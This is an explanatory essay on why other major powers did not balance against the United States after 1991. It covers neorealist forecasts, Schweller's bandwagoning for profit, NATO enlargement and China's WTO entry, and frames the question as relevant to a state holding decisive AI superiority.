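# Why other states did not balance against the United States after 1991, and what that implies for a state with decisive AI superiority

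## Balancing, unipolarity and the puzzle that arose in 1991

In international relations, balancing means building up arms or forming alliances to check a stronger or more threatening state. Many scholars came to treat it as close to a law that when one state grows strong enough to dominate the others, they will combine against it. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States far stronger than any other state, but the other major powers did not combine against it. Scholars have argued about the reasons ever since. The answer bears on how states would respond if one of them gained decisive AI superiority, meaning a lead in artificial intelligence large enough to let it impose its will on the others despite their resistance.

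### The powers in 1991

For about four decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were the two superpowers, each with its own allies and an enormous nuclear arsenal. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's alliance, disbanded in July 1991, and in December the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. Russia, the largest of them, kept the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council and the nuclear weapons but could not maintain the army. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, call Russia's decline between 1992 and 1998 probably the steepest peacetime loss of military power by any major state in history. By 2000 only a fifth of Russia's operational weapons were modern, compared with 60 to 80 per cent in the countries of NATO, the American-led alliance.

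*Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (Paul, 2005) lists Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and India as the states with the actual or potential means to organise a coalition against the United States. China in 1991 had nuclear weapons and the world's largest population, but it was still poor. Japan had the world's second-largest economy and newly reunified Germany had the largest in Europe, but both lacked nuclear weapons and hosted American troops. Britain and France had small nuclear arsenals and permanent seats on the Security Council. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and was poorer than any of the others.

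Four of the seven (Britain, France, Germany and Japan) were already American allies by treaty, which a simple count of potential opponents does not show. To join a coalition against the United States, they would first have had to leave the alliances that protected them.

### Anarchy, poles and hegemony

Theories of balancing start from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of a government above states, not disorder. A state under attack therefore has no higher authority to call on for help. McCallion (2024) draws the usual conclusion that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so each has to provide for its own defence and watch which others are getting stronger. That explainer, *Grand strategy*, was published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for a smaller American military role abroad.

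A great power is a state in the top military rank, which is how McCallion and most others in the debate use the term. The German historian Leopold von Ranke wrote in 1833 that a great power should also be able to hold out against all the others, even if they unite.

A pole is more than a great power in this loose sense. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses the standard definition, in which a pole has an especially large share of the resources that states can use to get what they want and excels in every kind, including population, territory, raw materials, economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. The second requirement rules out both Japan and Russia in 1991, since Japan was rich but lightly armed, and Russia had a vast territory and thousands of nuclear warheads but a failing economy. Ikenberry and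 colleagues report wide agreement that there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

Unipolarity means that one state, the unipole, is far stronger than every other. There is no fixed threshold, because a state's strength is judged against the other states of its day, but the United States clearly qualified. In 2006 it still accounted for close to half of the world's military spending.

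Hegemony means control over the terms on which other states act, whereas unipolarity describes only capabilities. A state can have the world's largest economy and best army and still fail to get its allies to do as it asks. In the 1960s, for example, the United States could not persuade its major European allies to help it fight in Vietnam. Authors do not always keep the two terms separate. Paul calls the United States a "constrained hegemon", meaning a very strong state whose institutions, domestic politics and nuclear-armed rivals all limit what it can do with its strength. Calling such a state a hegemon from the outset assumes an answer to one of the disputed questions, which is how far its power made other states obey it.

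### What weaker states can do

A state can check a stronger one by building up its own strength, which is called internal balancing, or by allying with other countries, which is called external balancing. Internal balancing was common during the Cold War. The United States, for example, spent heavily on nuclear weapons and military technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies in Europe. Britain and the United States balanced externally when they fought Hitler alongside Stalin's Soviet Union. Scholars call both forms hard balancing.

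Soft balancing is a later and more disputed idea. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) applies the term to measures that don't directly challenge American military strength but try to delay or undermine American policy through international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy. The term also covers refusing the use of military bases. Paul's example is the Kosovo crisis of 1999, when Russia and China kept the Security Council from approving NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, which NATO carried out without that approval.

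Instead of opposing a stronger or more threatening state, a weaker state can bandwagon, which means aligning with it for safety or gain, even without liking it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia and China sided with the United States in its campaign against terrorism. Both had regarded the Taliban government in Afghanistan as a danger on their own borders but had been unable to remove it themselves, and American forces promptly overthrew it.

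Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers and preparing for several outcomes without committing to either side. Russia sold weapons to both China and India around 2000. It sold the better ones to India because, as Brooks and Wohlforth report, many Russian analysts saw the Indian partnership as insurance against a stronger China.

Buck-passing means leaving it to others to check a strong state. McCallion recommends that Washington do this in Asia by letting Japan, India and China's other neighbours carry most of the burden of containing China. Buck-passing works well for the state that does it, as long as another state takes on the task.

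Underbalancing is a failure to respond, or too weak a response, to a threat that a state could have countered. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller 2004) includes governments that never see the danger, those that see it and choose to do nothing, and those that act half-heartedly. Schweller's book on the subject includes Britain and France between the world wars among its cases. Unlike the other terms, underbalancing cannot be observed directly, because applying the term means judging that there was a threat and that it deserved a stronger response. If American power after 1991 did not endanger the other major powers, then they did not underbalance by failing to form a coalition.

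### The puzzle

Scholars expected a coalition against the United States largely because of European history. In the sixteenth century the emperor Charles V ruled Spain, the Low Countries, much of Italy and the Austrian lands, and the Catholic king of France allied with the Ottoman sultan to fight him. Louis XIV of France faced a Grand Alliance of England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs. Napoleon fought one coalition after another, most of them centred on Britain, and the British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States allied against Hitler. The partners often had little in common except their enemy. How typical these cases are of the longer historical record is a separate question.

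Nothing similar happened to the United States. In 2005, Paul found no military coalition against it among the major powers and no significant rise in defence spending by China, France, Germany, India or Russia in response to its growing lead. Yet Washington had given them reasons to balance against it. It had extended NATO into Eastern Europe, towards Russia's borders, and was planning missile defences that, if they worked, would weaken the Russian and Chinese nuclear deterrents.

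The comparison is not entirely fair, because Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler led land powers with armies next door to their rivals, who stood to lose territory, dependencies or their independence. Paul thinks that fear of such losses produced the old coalitions and that its absence explains most of what happened after 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth cite the political scientist Jack Levy, who doubts that many of the older balance-of-power theorists would have predicted balancing against the United States. So the lack of balancing is hardest to explain for those who hold that concentrated power provokes opposition wherever it lies and whatever its owner does with it. The best known of them was Kenneth Waltz, whose theory dominated the field when the Soviet Union fell.

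### A test for balancing

Whether any state balanced against the United States depends on what counts as balancing. For a long time the literature used the term carelessly, so almost any act that annoyed Washington could qualify. Brooks and Wohlforth proposed a stricter standard. Their argument implies that an act counts as balancing only if it aims to check the stronger state's power and the state taking it would not have done so for other reasons.

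Governments commonly act for other reasons. They trade to make money, and they arm against neighbours, rebels or smugglers. They oppose a particular American policy because they think it foolish, without wanting to weaken the United States in general. Defying Washington can also win votes at home.

Suppose a coastal state orders 200 anti-ship missiles. It has an old quarrel with a neighbour over a strait, and the unipole's navy also patrols those waters. The missiles could sink either country's ships, so we can't tell from the weapons alone which navy the state is arming against. If it would still want all 200 missiles after the unipole's fleet went home for good, because the neighbour's navy is large and growing, then the purchase is ordinary regional defence. The missiles also force the unipole's navy to keep its distance, but that is a side effect of the purchase, not its purpose.

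But suppose the neighbour has only a dozen patrol boats, for which sixty missiles would be more than enough. If the government ordered the other 140 to keep the unipole's carriers away, only that part of the order is balancing. If it ordered them to enrich the defence minister's relatives, none of the order is balancing. Real arms purchases often have mixed motives, so it is more useful to ask how much smaller the order would have been without the unipole than whether the whole order is balancing.

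An outsider cannot rerun history without the unipole, so the evidence has to be indirect. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest asking whether the act is likely to seriously constrain the stronger state, and what the government is willing to give up for it. If the coastal state takes delivery of all 200 missiles even after the unipole threatens to cancel a trade agreement, it probably wanted them to counter the unipole. Speeches are much weaker evidence, because leaders have good reason to talk about resisting American dominance if they want applause or a better bargaining position, and those who are seriously trying to resist it may prefer to keep quiet.

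Brooks and Wohlforth's test works well on Russia's reasons for selling arms to China, but less well on China's reasons for buying them. Orders from the Russian state had fallen so far that only a tenth of defence firms received any in 2001, and exports kept factories and whole towns going. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Moscow would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its military budget by two-thirds. They concede that China wanted the weapons partly because of American military support for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, but they set this aside because China had sought a stronger position over Taiwan since 1949, long before unipolarity. This reasoning seems too quick, because a constant aim does not determine how many weapons a government buys or of what kind, and China's choices may well have depended on what the United States could send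 to the Taiwan Strait.

### Dislike, resistance and the distribution of power

In much of the debate since 1991, people have misunderstood each other because they did not distinguish three questions that need separate answers: whether other states disliked American power, whether they resisted it, and whether their resistance changed the distribution of power.

Other states' dislike of American dominance is easy to document. The presidents of France, Russia and China all said they wanted a multipolar world, one with several great powers. They also wanted growth and good relations with Washington, and they usually put these first when the goals conflicted. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001 that obliged them to consult each other about threats to their security, but it did not commit them to mutual defence.

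States can also resist a stronger power without changing the balance of power. The obstruction over Kosovo deprived the United States of some legitimacy but did not reduce its military power. France went further in the 1960s, when it pulled its forces out of NATO's military command and bought American gold to undermine the dollar-based monetary system. Few people at the time mistook France for an enemy, because they could compare it with the Soviet Union. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that this comparison disappeared in 1991, and since then it has been harder to tell how close a state that quarrels with Washington is to becoming a real rival.

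Power can also shift when no state is balancing. Russia sold arms for commercial reasons, but the sales moved weapons from an army that could not use them to one that could, and Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that this shifted the distribution of military power somewhat against the United States. Economic growth can cause a much larger shift.

Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), argued that defenders of American primacy conflated two of these questions by concluding from the absence of a new great power that nobody was balancing. He had a point, since an effort to balance can fail or be at an early stage. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), likewise wanted scholars to study "balancing" and the "balance of power" as separate subjects. People can also make the reverse error of inferring balancing from a shift in power, and they are most tempted to do so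 with China. Its rising share of world output is weak evidence of its intentions towards the United States, because a government has many reasons to want a richer country. How China spends the money is better evidence, and Brookings' *The Rise and Fall of the Unipolar Concert* classes its military build-up as active balancing largely on that basis, citing weapons suited to keeping American forces at a distance.

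## The 1990s prediction that other powers would restore a balance

Waltz and other neorealists, who explain the behaviour of states mainly by the distribution of power among them, expected American dominance to be brief. Between 1990 and 2000, several published predictions that named the countries they thought would catch up and, in some cases, a date.

### The reasoning

A government can count another country's tanks, but it cannot know what that country will want in twenty years, after several elections or a coup. Under anarchy, a prudent government therefore prepares for what a much stronger state could do to it, whatever that state seems to intend now. If enough weaker states balance against the stronger one, the gap closes. On this view, concentrated power is dangerous whoever holds it, because the holder may stop behaving well. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000),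 compared this view with the American founders' distrust of unchecked power at home, and asked why such power should be any safer between nations.

Waltz expected major states to balance when they had to, but he did not claim that every state would follow this reasoning. He thought states that neglected their security would be invaded or lose their independence.

The step from possible danger to actual spending is the weakest in the argument. Every state has several neighbours whose future conduct it cannot know, and no state can afford to arm against all of them. Japan cannot tell from uncertainty alone whether to worry more about the United States, an ocean away, or about China. Waltz's own case for a stronger Japan rests on China's growing military budget, North Korea's nuclear programme and Japanese doubts about American protection. If Japan had armed for these reasons, it might well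 have ended unipolarity, but by Brooks and Wohlforth's standard it would not have been balancing against the United States.

### The forecasts and their dates

John Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future* (1990) predicted that European states would balance against one another if the Cold War ended completely and both superpowers took their troops home. Europe would again have several competing great powers, among them Germany, France, Britain and a weakened Soviet Union. Mearsheimer expected NATO to decay without a Soviet threat and Germany to want nuclear weapons. He thought the coming decades would then be more violent than the Cold War, though probably less violent than the first half of the twentieth century.

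The phrase "unipolar moment" comes from the columnist Charles Krauthammer, whose essay *The Unipolar Moment* (1990) appeared while Iraq was occupying Kuwait. He thought that powers equal to the United States would emerge "in perhaps another generation or so". He also estimated that the moment would last three or four decades, or perhaps one if Americans ruined their own economy. He dismissed the usual candidates because Germany and Japan were rich but had kept a low profile since the invasion, Europe's governments had each responded in their own way, and Soviet power was declining rapidly. He doubted that wealth alone produces geopolitical influence, but he offered no theory of balancing.

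Layne made the most exact prediction in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), which was that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010, with Japan and Germany as the most likely new great powers. He argued that two earlier periods he considered unipolar, French dominance after 1660 and British dominance after 1860, had each prompted other states to become great powers. He also pointed to a Pentagon planning draft, leaked in March 1992, which proposed to deter potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role. The draft caused an outcry and later versions omitted the wording, but Layne believed it reflected official thinking.

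Waltz's article of the same year, *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, named Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China as candidates to become great powers within ten to twenty years. He still described the world as bipolar, though in an altered form, because Russia could look after itself and no new great power had appeared. In a passage quoted in *America and the Emerging Europe* (1995), he wrote that a united Western Europe would immediately be a great power, but he suspected that Germany might prefer to become one alone.

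By 2000 Waltz accepted that the system had become unipolar when the Soviet Union fell, but he called unipolarity the least durable arrangement. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that weaker states worry about how even a restrained power will behave later. Only the second reason concerns balancing. A unipole that exhausted itself would lose its position even if no other state opposed it, so its decline would be little evidence for balance-of-power theory. There was also little sign of exhaustion. American defence spending, which Krauthammer put at 5.4 per cent of national product in 1990, had fallen to about 3 per cent by 2000.

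In 2000 Waltz thought the powers that might restore a balance were the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, in a more distant future, Russia. He was scathing about Europe, which had the people, money and technology but could act abroad only by consensus, and he expected it to have little influence unless Germany lost patience and took the lead. He now saw the movement towards multipolarity happening in Asia. China would become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competently governed, because an economy growing at 7 to 9 per cent a year doubles in eight to ten years. Japan was reluctant to become one, but Waltz regarded a country with a great power's economy and no nuclear weapons as an anomaly that could not last. Japan's prime minister had told parliament in 1994 that the country was able to build them.

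He attributed the delay to the lack of other great powers in 1991. The coalitions that beat Napoleon and won the two world wars broke up after victory, and enough great powers remained for a new balance to form quickly, even in 1945, when there were only two. In 1991 only the United States remained, so other states first had to become great powers. William Wohlforth had argued a year earlier that this would take a very long time.

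### What the major powers did in the 1990s

NATO survived and, in March 1999, expanded from sixteen members to nineteen when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined. Later that month it went to war over Kosovo. The United States still had about 100,000 troops in Europe, down from more than 300,000.

Waltz predicted in 1993 that NATO would not last many more years. He conceded in 2000 that realists had got this wrong, and blamed "an underestimation of America's folly". He argued that a state without rivals can ignore the pressures of its situation for some time with little harm to itself. This may explain why Washington wanted to enlarge the alliance, but not why no European member left or why three former Soviet allies were so keen to join. He explained the members' choices better. He quoted a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on that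 of one of their own, and concluded that a distant hegemon is better than one next door. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that concentrated power is a danger whoever holds it.

Germany reduced its armed forces and defence spending in the 1990s. In the 1990 treaty on its reunification, it reaffirmed that it would not have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and agreed to limit its forces to 370,000 troops, although West Germany alone had kept nearly 500,000. Its defence spending fell from a little over 2.5 per cent of national income in 1990 to about 1.5 per cent in 2000.

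Japan's defence spending stayed at about 1 per cent of national income throughout the 1990s. Waltz pointed out that this still gave Japan the second or third largest defence budget in the world, and he was right that it had the skills and materials to build a nuclear bomb. But Japan did not build one, and in 1995 it supported the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither Japan nor Germany changed course after the Pentagon's draft planning guidance leaked in 1992, although the draft implied that Washington meant to keep them from becoming rivals.

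Russia and China came closer to what neorealists expected, at least in their rhetoric. In April 1997 Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin signed a joint declaration in favour of a multipolar world. A month later Yeltsin signed a cooperation agreement with NATO. In December 1998 Yevgeny Primakov, then Russia's prime minister, suggested a strategic triangle of Russia, China and India, but neither China nor India took it up. China spent the following year completing a trade agreement with the United States that opened the way for it to join the World Trade Organization.

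Chinese talk of multipolarity also predates unipolarity. *The Multipolarity Debate*, a survey of more than thirty Chinese authors, traces the official assessment to early 1986, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower. That assessment predicted American decline and five roughly equal powers. Chinese leaders who repeated it in 1997 were continuing a Cold War forecast, so their statements are poor evidence that China was reacting to unipolarity.

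China's military spending is harder to interpret. The official budget roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2000, but much of that was inflation, and the budget fell as a share of GDP because nominal GDP grew more than fivefold. The official figures also left out some items, including weapons bought abroad. In March 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China then ordered Russian destroyers armed with missiles designed to sink large warships. That order is the decade's best example of hard balancing. In the blog post *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate*, Nexon thinks that both China and Russia did some balancing, which people overlook because they expect every case to resemble the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914.

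Meanwhile the gap widened. *America Unrivaled*, a collection edited by Ikenberry (2002), reports that the US economy grew by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15 per cent and Japan's by 9 per cent. That is about 3, 1.8 and 1.1 per cent a year. The United States also cut its defence spending more slowly than the other major powers.

Neither Layne's deadline nor Waltz's had passed by 2000, so the record to that point shows only whether countries were moving in the predicted direction. Germany and Japan, the two countries the early forecasts relied on most, were not. Forecasters still expected multipolarity. PONARS Eurasia's *Russia's Strategic Partnerships and Global Security*, a policy memo from around 2000, described America's Cold War allies as still bandwagoning with it, but advised readers to prepare for multipolarity in the first quarter of the 21st century.

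### Can a prediction without a date be wrong?

Waltz defended his theory by saying that it could predict what would happen but not when. He argued that it explains the pressures on states, and that explaining how governments respond to those pressures requires a different kind of theory. In 2000 he wrote that the balance was forming slowly by our standards but that historians would see it come "in the blink of an eye", and he gave no new deadline.

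One objection is that this prediction can never be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a coalition will form later. Waltz also allowed that governments may ignore the pressure to balance, that weak and divided states may be unable to combine, and that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as he thought the United States had done in Europe. Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they cover almost any outcome.

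Critics had made a broader version of this charge before Waltz wrote. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), John Vasquez applied a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A research programme is in decline if its defenders keep amending it to absorb contrary evidence and the amendments yield no new predictions that turn out to be true. Vasquez thought that work on balancing was in decline by this standard. When historians found states that had not balanced against the strongest power, realists proposed that states balance against threats instead, or pass the buck to others, or bandwagon for profit, until some realist theory could accommodate nearly any behaviour.

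In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik objected instead that realists were explaining cases that did not fit their theory with beliefs, domestic politics and institutions, the causes that rival theories had long emphasised. Waltz's appeal to American folly is open to the same objection, since folly is not part of the distribution of power.

Waltz replied that his critics had misread the theory. It does not imply that states always, or even usually, balance, so counting the cases in which they bandwagon does not refute it. He called this mistake "the numerical fallacy". He was impressed instead that balancing keeps recurring, over centuries and among very different states.

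Waltz was right that a theory can be useful without dates. Seismologists cannot say when a fault will next produce a large earthquake, but we can check their claim that one is coming by measuring the strain building up in the rock. We could similarly check Waltz's prediction against military budgets, weapons programmes and alliance talks, and he did claim to see balancing tendencies already at work. By those measures, balancing effort was falling in Germany, flat in Japan and rising modestly in China. Waltz attributed the delay to a shortage of great powers, which explains why no balance existed in 2000 but not why Germany halved its defence effort. A country that feared American power and was too weak to match it should have been trying to become stronger.

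The eventual end of unipolarity would support Waltz only if other powers caught up at least partly because they set out to check the United States. They could also catch up simply by growing faster, and Krauthammer, who had no theory of balancing, also expected unipolarity to end.

### Attempts to rescue the theory

Layne admitted in 2006 that his prediction and Waltz's had been wrong, for three reasons. They had overlooked that American power gives other major states reasons to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. They had not foreseen that internal problems would limit what Russia, China, Germany and Japan could do. And they had not understood that balancing against a state that is already dominant is harder than stopping one that is still rising. Layne nevertheless stood by the reasoning behind his forecast and thought that China's rise might be starting to fulfil it.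 If states have good reason to align with the unipole, though, the original theory does not explain when that reason outweighs their reasons to oppose it.

He also proposed a wider idea of balancing, which he called leash-slipping. A state does this when it builds up its forces to conduct its own foreign policy, not because it fears that the hegemon will attack it. The European Union's decision in December 1999 to create a force of up to 60,000 troops for crises and peacekeeping looks like an example. Its members wanted to be able to act in places like the Balkans without waiting for the United States. Such a force might make Europe less dependent, but it would be too small to do much to check American power. The motive also differs from the one Waltz began with, which was fear of how a stronger state might behave in the future.

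Nexon doubted that wider definitions could save balance-of-power theory. His 2009 review of four books on the subject separated three kinds of theory that the debate had treated as one. A theory of balancing explains when states try to check a stronger power, whether or not they succeed. A theory of power balances explains when power ends up evenly spread, which can happen just because some states grow faster than others. In balance-of-power theory, the most ambitious of the three, an even spread is the normal condition of international politics. Counting leash-slipping or diplomatic obstruction as balancing adds cases of states trying to check a stronger power, but it does not make power any more evenly spread. Nexon thought a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive, but that realists would do better to study the many ways states compete for power, including those that do not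 change the strongest state's position.

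## Siding with the United States for profit after the Cold War

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that many states join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it, whereas Waltz expected states to join the weaker side. If other governments stood to gain enough from siding with the United States, they had a reason not to oppose it even if they worried about its power.

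### Gain as a motive

Randall Schweller, who later developed the idea of underbalancing, thought scholars had missed much bandwagoning because they defined it too narrowly. Stephen Walt's study of alliances in the Middle East had found that states usually balance, but it looked only at states facing a serious threat and defined bandwagoning as giving in to that threat. A government that joined the winning side for a slice of territory would not have counted. In Schweller's view, states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they want, which they may do without being threatened.

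Schweller compares what a state would sacrifice to gain more of what it values, *x*, with what it would sacrifice to defend what it already has, *y*. The state's interest is *x* − *y*, which is negative for a broadly satisfied state and positive for a revisionist one, meaning one that would use force to change the existing order. He names four types of state after animals.

| Type | Would pay to defend what it has | Would pay to gain more | Usual behaviour |
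|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | A high price | A low price | Balances, or leaves balancing to others |
| Lamb | A low price | A low price | Appeases, follows the winning side or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | A high price | A higher one | Follows a stronger state for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | Far less than it would pay to gain more | Almost anything, even its survival | Attacks, and draws followers |

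The subtraction loses information. A state willing to sacrifice 2 to defend its possessions and 1 to gain more scores −1, and so does a state willing to sacrifice 9 and 8. We need both numbers to see that the first is a lamb, which would hardly fight for anything, and the second is a lion, which would fight hard.

Schweller also uses "balance of interests" to mean the strength of the satisfied states relative to the revisionist ones. If the satisfied states are much stronger, the system is stable, however unevenly power is divided among them. On this view, a very strong state need not provoke a coalition against it if the other major powers like the existing arrangements. In 1994 Schweller thought the major powers were coming to agree on an acceptable status quo, and he expected them to cooperate much as the European powers had after 1815.

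One of Schweller's historical cases is Napoleon's alliance with the mid-sized German states. In a treaty of August 1805, Napoleon promised to increase the power of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria promised him 20,000 troops. The next year he formed the Confederation of the Rhine and enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt at the expense of their tiny neighbours. Baden's ruler claimed to be defending the independence of the German states, but he had already gained a good deal of land through French support. Fear is harder to rule out as a motive than Schweller suggests, since an Austrian army invaded Bavaria about two weeks after the treaty. Still, the rewards were real, and Schweller thinks Napoleon could have kept most of Europe on his side if he had not repeatedly attacked his own allies and neutral states.

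### The countries that asked to join NATO

At the start of 1990, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia belonged to the Warsaw Pact and had Soviet troops on their soil. In *We All Fall Down* (2024), the historian Simon Miles uses the archives of five former Pact members to explain why they turned west so quickly. He concludes that at the Pact's summit in June 1990, most of Moscow's allies worried less about their security than about missing economic opportunities in the West. Czechoslovak diplomats had written that spring that economic and technological strength would decide a country's power in future, and that Moscow could offer little of either. They chiefly wanted to join the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and saw NATO as a possible step towards membership. Britain and France told them they were not ready to join the Community.

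Fear of Moscow soon became more prominent. Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, and several Warsaw Pact members hurried to dissolve the alliance before Moscow could use force against them too. Miles reports that by May, Czechoslovak officials planned to balance against the Soviet Union by building ties with the United States, NATO and the European Community. Lech Wałęsa, Poland's president, told Bill Clinton in April 1993 that "we are all afraid of Russia", according to the Clinton Library's record of their meeting (1993). Time's *How Clinton Decided on NATO Expansion* recounts that during the same visit to Washington, Wałęsa and the Czech president, Václav Havel, urged Clinton to admit their countries to NATO. The Pentagon did not want a larger and more expensive alliance.

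The applicants sought an enlargement of NATO that some Americans already wanted. In *Eastbound and down*, Shifrinson (2020) found that American support for enlargement began under George H. W. Bush, between 1990 and 1992, and connects it with an effort to suppress rival Soviet and West European plans for the continent's security. If so, Poland and its neighbours chose among options that Washington had helped to narrow. They also had little bargaining power. In January 1994 Clinton told Havel that the allies had not agreed to extend formal security guarantees, according to American records in *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative to expanded NATO* (National Security Archive, 2018). Two years later Wałęsa, by then out of office, told Clinton that "all depends really on what you in America decide" (Clinton Library, 1996).

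In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO and gained its promise, backed by American forces, to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. In return they accepted a duty to help defend the other members and had to bring their armies up to NATO's standards. NATO also expected applicants to settle disputes with their neighbours. In September 1996 Hungary signed a treaty with Romania in which both countries gave up any territorial claims on each other, although Hungary had lost Transylvania to Romania after the First World War. In the 1930s Hungary had been one of Schweller's jackals and received parts of Czechoslovakia for siding with Hitler. To join the stronger side in the 1990s, it had to renounce such claims, so its alignment gave its neighbours no reason to fear for their territory.

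Hungary soon had to act on its obligations as a member. Twelve days after it joined, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, a neighbour with about 300,000 ethnic Hungarians, and Hungary let the alliance's aircraft use its airspace.

Opposing Washington would probably have brought exclusion rather than active punishment. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, became increasingly authoritarian and sought closer ties with Moscow, and in 1997 NATO did not invite Slovakia to join. It joined in 2004, after voters had removed him. A country outside NATO could have tried to stay neutral between Germany and Russia, or relied on a pan-European organisation in which Moscow would have had a say. Neither option appealed to governments that had just escaped Soviet control.

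The prospect of profit explains why Central and Eastern European states rushed towards Western markets better than it explains why they wanted to join NATO. They would probably have wanted an American security guarantee even if it had brought them no money, because they were also balancing against Russia. By siding with the United States they deprived Moscow of possible partners, but none of them could have led a coalition against the United States. China was a much more serious candidate to lead one.

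### China's entry into the World Trade Organization

China spent fifteen years negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and enforces rules for most of the world's trade. It had to satisfy the members as a group and reach separate agreements with the 37 that asked for one. It signed its agreement with the United States in November 1999 and became a member on 11 December 2001.

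China's main commercial gain was more secure access to the American market. From 1980 the president had to renew China's normal trade status every year, and Congress could try to overturn the decision. Without renewal, the average American tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 to about 37 per cent. Anyone considering building an export factory in China had to allow for that risk. The United States made the status permanent from January 2002, and China could now take trade disputes to the WTO. Morrison's report for Congress, *China and the World Trade Organization* (2002), adds that Beijing wanted recognition as an economic power and a part in writing trade rules. Chinese reformers also hoped to defend unpopular changes at home as international obligations.

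China made large concessions to join the World Trade Organization. It agreed to cut its average industrial tariff from 24.6 to 9.4 per cent and its tariffs on cars from 80–100 per cent to 25 per cent by 2006. It promised to open banking, insurance and telecommunications further to foreign companies and to stop making investors hand over technology. It also allowed the United States to restrict surges of Chinese imports. Morrison expected the reforms to cost many farmers and workers in inefficient state firms their jobs, at least at first. These terms are hard to reconcile with Schweller's claim that bandwagoning rarely involves costs.

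The United States bought about $100 billion of Chinese goods in 2000, equal to roughly 8 per cent of China's GDP, although imported parts accounted for much of that value. If China had tried to organise a coalition against the United States, it would have risked losing those sales and the foreign investment that depended on them.

Events in 1999 suggest how much Beijing wanted the trade agreement. In May, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington said it was an accident, but many Chinese did not believe it. Beijing broke off the trade talks but resumed them in September and signed two months later.

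China joined the WTO but not an American alliance, and it kept buying Russian weapons for a possible war over Taiwan. It wanted a larger place in the American-led economy and a smaller American military role near its coast. Schweller's scheme gives each state a single score, so it does not easily fit a government that is fairly satisfied with the trading system but dissatisfied with its borders.

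### How rewards can become punishments

Access to the American market was a powerful reward because the United States imported more than any other country and could open or close its market to one country at a time.

The dollar works in a similar way. Companies use it to borrow and to price goods even when no American is involved, and their banks usually settle the payments through accounts in New York. This makes trade easier for countries on good terms with Washington, but it also brings their banks within reach of American law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Washington has also used financial pressure on allied governments. When Britain invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, the United States blocked a loan Britain needed to support the pound, and lifted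 the block only after Britain agreed to withdraw.

The US Navy makes shipping safer for almost everyone, so in peacetime a country benefits whether or not it sides with Washington. China could import oil across the Indian Ocean without paying for a fleet to guard the route. But in a war, the US Navy could stop those tankers, and Chinese strategists have worried about this since at least the early 2000s. American protection of the sea lanes therefore encouraged China to trade but also gave it a reason to build its own navy.

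Economic punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. In 1993 Clinton made the next renewal of China's trade status depend on progress on human rights. Beijing conceded little, American companies objected to losing business, and Clinton renewed the status anyway in 1994. A threat to cut off trade might have been more credible against a Chinese-led military coalition, which would have alarmed Americans far more. But such threats often give other countries a reason to look for new partners, as some American allies have done since 2025.

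### Did profit prevent balancing?

Trade with the United States may have made balancing unattractive, but governments may also have traded freely because they already felt safe. For Japan and West Germany, safety largely came first, since their trade with the United States grew within alliances formed against the Soviet Union. Their prosperity gave them a reason to stay in those alliances after 1991, but American protection had made that prosperity easier to achieve, so the two cannot be cleanly separated.

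Russia and India provide a better test because neither traded much with the United States in the 1990s. If trade restrained the major powers, these two should have been the most willing to form a coalition, but they did not. Russia still had something to lose because it needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence. India had only begun to open its economy in 1991 and had less at stake. Military weakness, or a belief that the United States would not attack them, explains their restraint at least as well as profit does.

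China kept pursuing trade with the United States even after it had reason to feel less secure, first when American carriers arrived near Taiwan in 1996 and again when its embassy in Belgrade was bombed in 1999. This is evidence against the idea that states traded with the United States only because they felt safe. Trade did not stop China from arming. At most, it gave Beijing a reason to arm gradually and avoid an open break. Even that restraint can fail, as it did in 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war although they were among each other's best customers.

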